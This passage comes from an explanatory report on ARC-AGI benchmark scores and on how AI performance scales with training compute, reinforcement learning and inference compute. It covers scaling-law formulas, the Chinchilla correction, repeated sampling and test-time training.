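The list has no column for the harness. The scores near 100% probably come from setups like the one that gave Astra 99.9%, so comparing them with Astra's 62.7% would overstate the progress since September.

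Models with similar scores on the older tests can have very different scores on the newest. Inkling 2 Small is two points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2, yet it scores under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. No model dated between October 7 and November 20 scored between 6% and 97% on that test. Different harnesses may explain part of this split, and RHAE's squaring and level weights widen it.

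Only the best AI models have passed the human baseline. Mercury 3 Preview scores about two points above the average person on ARC-AGI-2 but makes almost no progress on ARC-AGI-3.

### Competition entries and self-reported scores

Under the competition's compute limit, AI still scores well below the average person on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025 and that the best scored 24% on the private set, 36 points below the average person. At about the same time, GPT-5.2 Pro scored six points below the average person.

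A 2026 entry has narrowed the competition gap a little. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that searches for rules without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks. They also combined it with the 2025 winner, and they report that the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is about seven points above the 2025 winning score and 28 points below the average person's score.

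Self-reported scores on ARC-AGI-3 were higher than the verified ones during the summer. On July 29, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could score 38.3% with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarize old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8%, which would be nearly a fivefold increase. But OpenAI titled its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

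Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reported that, in response to OpenAI's results, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but said that general settings are fair if they are open to every customer and companies report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that scores are harder to compare when companies use different settings. Five weeks later, the foundation published two scores for Astra, one for each kind of harness.

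ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on the public games, also dated July 29, for a system called Tycho. Its developers, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, also worked on the survey. Tycho can build a working model of a game's rules in code and test it before planning its moves. Its score is hard to interpret because developers can study the public games in advance. In an experiment that The Decoder described in March, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

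### Time from release to the human line

The time AI needed to reach the level of an average person fell from about five years on the first test to about five months on the third. The picture is less regular for stricter standards:

| Test | Release | Verified score at about the average human level | Time taken | Stricter standard | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 (o3-preview) | 5 years 1 month | 97%, as scored by one of the first two testers | At most 6 years 8 months |
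| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 10–11 months | 100%, the human panel score | Not reached after 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | About 5 months | 100% RHAE | Under 8 months |

The September date for ARC-AGI-3 is approximate in a way the other dates aren't, because Astra's score with the Standard harness falls in the middle of the range estimated for an average person. Astra may or may not have passed the true average. With the other harness, its score is far above the whole range.

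These intervals are a poor basis for predicting how long AI will take to reach the average human level on the next test, partly because each test was released at a different stage of AI development. ARC-AGI-1 came out before GPT-3 existed, and most of its five years passed before companies had models that could reason at length about a puzzle. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3-preview had shown what such models could do. Regardless of release dates, the three dates when AI reached the average human level are about 14 months and then seven months apart. That is still an acceleration, but it is based on only two intervals.

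The designers' choice of tasks also affects the interval. They built the second and third versions to expose weaknesses in existing systems, so scores started near zero even for models that were capable at other work. Models would have reached human-level scores sooner on a slightly easier ARC-AGI-2 and later on a harder one. The change to RHAE also means that five months on a scale of squared efficiency has no exact equivalent on a scale of tasks solved.

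Developers of later models could also prepare for the format. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5, unlike earlier models, after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and considers it plausible that the company trained on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that it trained on the hidden games. OpenAI had already prepared a model in a similar way, training o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Publication alone can't explain the short intervals, because developers had the ARC-AGI-1 format and 800 of its tasks for five years before a model passed the average person. Companies may now put more effort into such tasks, and their training methods may be better at turning that effort into higher scores.

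ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its test each year up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop. Case and Danger describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as "open-ended innovation". If its designers again select tasks that people can do and current models can't, the gap between AI and human scores will be wide at release, however well AI has done on the first three versions.

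## Returns to training compute

OpenAI's language models gained only five points on ARC-AGI-1 between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, even though the company greatly increased the compute it used for training. Over the same years, researchers learned to forecast quite accurately how much a bigger training run would improve a model's predictions of text. Better prediction usually makes a model better at solving problems, but the size and timing of the improvement vary from task to task.

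### Scaling laws for prediction error

During pretraining, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.61.

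Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and compared their losses. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss followed a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the training text and how that text is split into tokens. Since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The trend showed no sign of levelling off in their experiments, but they noted that it must level off before the loss reaches zero.

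Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with three terms to more than 400 training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even an ideal predictor would often give the actual next token much less than a 100% chance. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can lower.

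Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights, so *C* is about 6*ND*. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer divides the compute budget optimally between model size and training text, the reducible loss falls as a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β).

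The original constants contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that this was because their fitting program had averaged errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The original paper also reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

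| Quantity | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |

The correction makes compute look slightly more productive, but it also raises the floor that no amount of compute can get below. The original constants imply that the best use of a compute budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own model, Chinchilla.

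### Why one formula gives 11% and the other 30%

The 11% is a share of the whole loss, and the 30% is a share of the reducible part only. The table below applies the corrected formula to training runs that divide their compute in the best way:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.74 | 2.55 | – |
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | 9.7% |
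| 10²² | 0.32 | 2.14 | 7.1% |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | 5.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.14 | 1.96 | 3.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2.4% |

The reducible loss falls by a third in every row. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage each time, because the irreducible part makes up more of what remains. At 10²¹ FLOP, the fall in total loss is close to the 11% in the first formula, but at 10²⁵ it is less than a quarter of that.

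*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced the disagreement to three choices in the earlier study. Kaplan and colleagues left out an irreducible term, trained mostly small models, and excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model's parameters. Pearce and Song used the corrected formula to simulate training runs under those conditions. Fitting the simpler power law to the results gave an exponent of 0.069, close to the 2020 study's. So the two formulas roughly agree at small scales, and the later one is the better guide for large models.

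The formula is still only a rough guide at the bottom of the table, because *E* has a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts the loss of larger models less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

### The scaling paradox

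By Toby Ord's figures, training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a 70-fold increase each time. Each new model was obviously better than the one before, so scaling looked like a great success. But in almost any other activity, people would expect an improvement from 70 times the resources, and needing the same increase again for the next improvement would look like a sign of failure. Ord calls this a scaling paradox.

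Ord argues that the usual charts hide this because their compute axes are logarithmic. He uses the inverse of the loss as a measure of accuracy and calculates from the 2020 power law that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He considers many benchmark trends even worse, because scores rise by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. Computer scientists usually regard a method as brute force if it needs exponentially more compute for steady gains.

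Ord thinks better algorithms don't remove the problem. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that training compute grew fourfold a year while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Such progress reduces the compute needed for every score but doesn't change the slope of returns.

He accepts that the spending may have been rational, because companies started from budgets small enough to afford many tenfold increases, and a system able to do a large share of human work would be worth an enormous amount. The paradox is therefore about efficiency, since progress can be fast while the return on each extra unit of compute keeps shrinking.

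The 20th power exaggerates the inefficiency, however, because it is based on the total loss, some of which no model could remove. Under the corrected formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, compared with a million times as much to halve the total loss under the 2020 law. A 70-fold increase would cut the reducible loss by slightly more than half. Each GPT generation was a substantial improvement by that measure, although the compute required still rose steeply.

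Small changes in total loss can also accompany large changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla used about the same training compute as an older model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a total loss only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

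Another way to judge the returns is to compare models with the spread of ability among people. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that ten times the effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms) moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. A gain of one standard deviation takes a median worker to about the 84th percentile. The estimate rests partly on GPT-4's exam results, which were about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5's, and the post describes it as speculative, with "huge error bars". If it is about right, each tenfold increase produces a gain people would notice, despite the exponential costs Ord describes.

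### Small gains over long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use long tasks to argue against the pessimistic reading of scaling. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, so the longest task it can complete with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

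| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

Raising the accuracy per step from 90% to 95% adds 25 points to the success rate on a ten-step task. It also halves the error rate, which roughly doubles the length of task the model can handle. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a single step, so it would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

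The same arithmetic was once used to argue for pessimism. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, Boaz Barak warned that a model with 95% accuracy may go "off the rails" in a conversation of more than 20 steps, and the formula gives it only a 36% chance of getting through 20. Errors compound in both arguments, but the pessimistic one is about how far a model falls short today, while the optimistic one is about how much the next small improvement would add.

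The argument shows that shrinking gains on a benchmark need not mean shrinking gains in usefulness, but it does less to answer Ord's point about how much compute the gains require. When errors are rare, the manageable length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. That would take a million times as much compute if the error rate fell as slowly as the loss does in the 2020 law, or about 49 times as much if it fell like the reducible loss in the corrected formula. The formula for long tasks doesn't include compute, so it can't be used to tell which figure is closer.

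Sinha and colleagues measured the effect by giving models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and having them keep a running total as they received one word at a time. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, and larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when it had to answer without reasoning first.

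Models that don't reason before each answer do far worse on long tasks than their near-perfect accuracy on the first step would suggest, because their accuracy falls as the task goes on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Scaling up the model didn't fix this, but having it reason before each answer did. A simple formula that assumes constant accuracy therefore overstates how long models without such reasoning can keep going.

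### From loss to task scores

ARC-AGI gives no credit for a partly correct grid, so its scores can stay near zero while a model improves. A typical grid has 90 cells. If a model got each cell right independently with 95% probability, it would produce a perfect grid only 1% of the time. At 99% it would succeed 40% of the time, and at 99.9%, 91% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that infers the wrong rule will usually get many cells wrong at once. But the example shows how steady improvement on individual cells could look like a sudden jump in the score.

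Researchers disagree about how many apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that most of them come from it. When Schaeffer's team scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it would need to change, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the gains became smooth. The survey objects that their statistical test for jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, it would not detect a jump if four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

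Some jumps also persist under measures that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes three tasks on which scores rose abruptly under every available measure. For multiple-choice exams, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaces right-or-wrong marks with the probability a model gives the correct option. That probability also stays flat until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and then climbs.

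A jump in performance between one smaller model and one larger model may appear partly because one run was lucky. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition and changed only the random seed, the starting number that determines a run's random choices. The results fell into clusters, even on a continuous measure of error.

Forecasters usually try to get around these problems by predicting the loss from the compute, then using an S-shaped curve to predict the score from the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the second step assumes that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task score, and that the relation is S-shaped. The first assumption is doubtful because a model can get better at predicting ordinary prose without getting better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether it solves a puzzle.

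Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such predictions would work by examining how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, they worsened, rose and fell, changed erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Two research groups trained models on the same text, but scores on a test of common-sense questions improved smoothly in one group's experiments and went up and down in the other's. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better methods might overcome.

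Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted the score, *Q*, directly from compute:

−ln(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^α

They fitted this to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged about two percentage points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 points on school maths problems. Two of the benchmarks have "ARC" in their names but are sets of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

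The formula produces an S-curve. With an invented exponent of 0.3 and a starting score of 0.2%, successive tenfold increases in compute would give 4%, 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90%. The returns slope rises from four points to 25 and then falls to nine, although the underlying process hasn't changed. The first two scores alone would give little indication of the later ones.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe, chose popular benchmarks and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes an even more accurate forecast, also with a controlled recipe. It predicted a score of 38.4% on a group of tasks, and the model scored 38.7%, though the forecasters had selected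 tasks in advance. Prediction works best when the method stays the same, the model can already do some of the task and the extrapolation is short. At least the second condition did not hold for early language models on ARC-AGI.

### Base models on ARC-AGI-1

A base model has had pretraining but little or no reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The GPT series up to GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of pretraining alone. ARC Prize reports that on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored about 10%.

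By Ord's figures, GPT-4 took about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, so nearly two tenfold increases barely raised the score. (The 10,000-fold growth in language models mentioned earlier must start from models much smaller than GPT-3.) OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so the slope between them is uncertain. It was about five points per tenfold increase in compute if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o, or 2.5 points if it used 100 times as much.

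Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, concluded that more pretraining would not have solved the test. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of small programs learned from human writing. It can retrieve one and apply it, but it can't combine several into a new program when a task requires one. No base model answering directly came near the pooled result of the 2020 program searches.

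The scores fit his account, but also the flat bottom of an S-curve. In the invented example above, two tenfold increases in compute raise the score from 4% to 45%. Since a single wrong cell makes an answer incorrect, we also can't tell from the scores whether GPT-4 was getting better at finding rules but still making mistakes in the grid. Greenblatt scored 50% on the public tasks by sampling many candidate programs from GPT-4o, which suggests that the model could produce more correct rules than its direct answers showed.

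Even on the optimistic reading, at five points per tenfold increase in training compute, pretraining would need another ten tenfold increases to go from GPT-4.5's score to the average human score of 60.2%, unless the curve became steeper. Nobody found out whether it would have, because companies changed how they trained their models.

### Reinforcement learning

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used while answering. Both showed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis covering a factor of about 100.

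Accuracy rose more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with inference compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from the plotted lines that 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times the inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Those are gains of roughly 16 and 30 points per tenfold increase, respectively. A later chart for o3 supports the lower figure, with accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

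Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training, compared with 100 times the inference compute. Ord checked this against OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3, and o3 matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts.

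Ord also makes a much rougher comparison with pretraining. Two earlier studies estimated that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Combining this with the slopes from OpenAI's charts, he calculates that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a model learns little from each attempt. Pretraining supplies a correct answer for every token, while reinforcement learning may show only whether a long solution was correct. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

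Poor returns did not stop reinforcement learning from being a bargain at first, because companies started with so little of it. Suppose it begins at 1% of the pretraining compute:

| Reinforcement learning (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord reads each row as adding about the same number of points, but the first increase adds only 9% to total compute, while the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind.

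His numbers depend only on charts of one company's models on one exam, and OpenAI has published no such training curve for ARC-AGI. He infers from the similar performance of other companies' models that those companies get similar returns, but they could have reached the same level with a different mix of methods. The effects of training and inference compute are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of longer reasoning, so some of the gain on the first chart may come from the model writing more as training progresses.

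Redwood Research assessed some of the same models more favourably. On AIME and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 was about one human standard deviation better than its preview version, and o3 was about one better than o1. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. Redwood Research agrees with Ord that each gain takes about ten times as much training compute, but puts more weight on the size of the gain.

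In November 2025, Ord expected that another ten or 100 times as much reinforcement learning might bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which further increases would cost too much. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 has since risen from 37.6% to 95.8%. That rise may reflect the jumps he expected, but it could equally have come from better training methods, larger base models or more inference compute. The companies have not published the training figures needed to separate these causes.

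## Returns to compute spent on each task

A model's score also depends on how much computing it does while solving a task. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* estimates how much of reasoning models' improvement on a practice version of the AIME exam came from longer reasoning and how much from reinforcement learning itself. It attributes 45 points to longer reasoning and four to reinforcement learning. The estimate uses a straight trend line, but longer reasoning still gets the larger share with an S-curve.

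Developers can spend inference compute on a novel-rule task by letting the model reason longer, having it make many attempts and choosing among them, or training it briefly on the task's own examples. Many systems combine these methods.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model generates each token based on all the text so far, so it can propose a rule, check it against the example pairs, and try another if the first doesn't fit. Companies usually offer an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons.

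More reasoning effort can raise the score a lot, but only on tasks that aren't too hard for the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that moving the released o3 from low to medium effort raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 41% to 53%. On ARC-AGI-2, the same change raised the cost per task from $1.22 to $2.52 but the score only from 1.9% to 2.9%.

Extra reasoning is often wasted on easy tasks. When o3 solved a task at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer. The answers that took longest were the most likely to be wrong, presumably because hard tasks take longer. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks before the tests timed out, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize warned against using the 82% figure because o3 had finished the easier tasks first.

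A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, shows how quickly the gains can run out. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores and cost per task on the two older tests:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
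| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | Timed out | – |

On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort raised the cost by 42% and the score by 9.5 points. That rate is equivalent to about 62 points per tenfold increase in cost, though the actual increase was far smaller. The next step up in effort cost 15% more and added 0.4 points, which is less than one task out of 120. On ARC-AGI-1, going from high to max effort more than doubled the cost and added half a point.

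The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reports similar plateaus in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It found that scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any level of inference compute. Below the plateau, a developer can replace some training with inference. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute, and even more on long, hard tasks.

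### Many attempts

The arithmetic of repeated attempts starts with a single task. If a model has probability *p* of solving it in one attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.95, so this chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

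Benchmark scores rise much more slowly because they average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has five tasks, and the model's chance of solving each in one attempt is a tenth of its chance on the one before:

| Attempts | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 29% |
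| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 39% | 88% |

The chance of solving Task C rises from 4.9% to near certainty as the attempts increase from ten to 1,000, but the average across tasks rises by 18 to 20 points with each tenfold increase. This is because each tenfold increase makes roughly one more of the five tasks solvable. If the tasks' difficulties were spread over ten factors of ten instead of five, the average would rise by about ten points each time. The slope of a sampling curve therefore depends on how the tasks' difficulties are spread, as well as on the model.

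Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens. They used repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of total failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate instead followed a slower relation:

−ln(average success rate) ≈ *ak*^−*b*

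Here *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and test. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this power law appears for large *k* only if enough problems have a tiny chance of success, *p*. Near zero, the number of problems at each value of *p* must also follow a power law, with exponent *b* − 1. Gains are slow because many problems are very hard. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average success rate would be *k*/(*k* + 1), which is already 91% after ten attempts.

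The formula also assumes that *p* is above zero. If a model never proposes the right rule, more attempts don't help.

### Choosing among the attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an openly available coding model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The 56% result beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which scored 43%.

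Higher coverage raises the score only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. Software issues come with tests that a computer can run. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 allow a similar check because their example pairs show both the input and the correct output. If the model writes its proposed rule as a program, a computer can run the program on each example input and discard the program if any output is wrong.

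In the two-by-two task described at the start, a program that fills the grid with colour 1 reproduces the first pair but fails the second, where the colour is 4. A program that spreads whatever colour it finds reproduces all three pairs. But a program that spreads only colours 1, 4 and 6 also reproduces all three, then gives the wrong answer for the test input, which has colour 8. Systems therefore often run every surviving program on the test input and submit the most common answers.

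A model that writes the output grid directly produces no program to run. Its developers can still take a vote among its attempts and submit the two most common grids, since two answers are permitted, but more attempts don't always help. If the right grid appears in 10% of attempts and no wrong grid appears in more than 5%, more attempts make the right grid more likely to win. But if two wrong grids each appear in 15% of attempts, more attempts make it more likely that both submitted answers will be wrong.

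### Test-time training

Test-time training adjusts the model's weights before it answers. Suppose a task has three example pairs. The system hides the output of the third pair, has the model predict it from the other two, and adjusts the weights based on the error. It then does the same with each of the other pairs. This does not require the answer to the real test input.

Three pairs give only three exercises, so developers make more by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping the colours, applying the same change to every grid in the task. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes making ten altered versions of each exercise, for a total of 12,000 for the public evaluation set. The training run also included 10,000 other ARC-like tasks to keep the model from adapting too narrowly.

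After this training, the model can answer several altered versions of the test input. The system then reverses the alterations, for example by rotating an answer back to its original orientation, and chooses a final answer by vote. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that answering altered versions and voting raised accuracy on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks 2.6-fold, and that test-time training raised it a further threefold, for a combined improvement of nearly eightfold. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's competition, calls test-time training a dominant approach among entries based on language models.

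Those figures compare using the method with not using it. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, tested the effect of using more of it by varying the amount of training on each task for two small neural networks, VARC (18 million parameters) and TRM (7 million). For a typical task with three pairs, they showed the network either about 15,000 or about 300,000 examples, counting repeats and altered versions. They made this comparison under ten combinations of pretraining and alterations for each network.

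Showing the networks the larger number of examples raised the score every time. The median gain was 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, or 4.7 and 4.2 points per tenfold increase in examples. Networks without pretraining gained more, between 8 and 19 points. Processing time also rose, from about two minutes per task to between 22 and 30. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations may be noise.

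The same experiments compared using 51 and 1,001 altered versions of each task. With the larger amount of training, using 1,001 made the correct grid appear among VARC's candidates more often in all five pretraining settings. But the official score, which allows two answers, fell in three of the five because voting more often failed to select the correct grid.

### Three measurements on one scale

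In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt used the example pairs to filter a large number of programs. GPT-4o received each task as both an image and text, reasoned about the rule, and wrote a Python program to carry it out. It did this about 5,000 times per task. Greenblatt's system then took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what each one produced on the examples, and sampled about 3,000 attempted corrections. The system chose three answers to submit by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example.

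Greenblatt measured how the score rose with the number of programs sampled per task, using the best prompt and no corrections. The score was 30% with 1,024 programs and 34% with 2,048. A line fitted over a wider range gave a gain of about three points for each doubling of programs, or about ten points for each tenfold increase.

How the samples were used mattered as much as how many there were. Correcting programs raised the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt calculated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken about 100,000 programs per task, while the whole system used about 8,000. The results come from 100 public tasks and have a standard error of five points. Under the current limit of two answers, the score drops to 48%.

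The second measurement comes from o3-preview. OpenAI had ARC Prize test it with six samples per task and then with 1,024:

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

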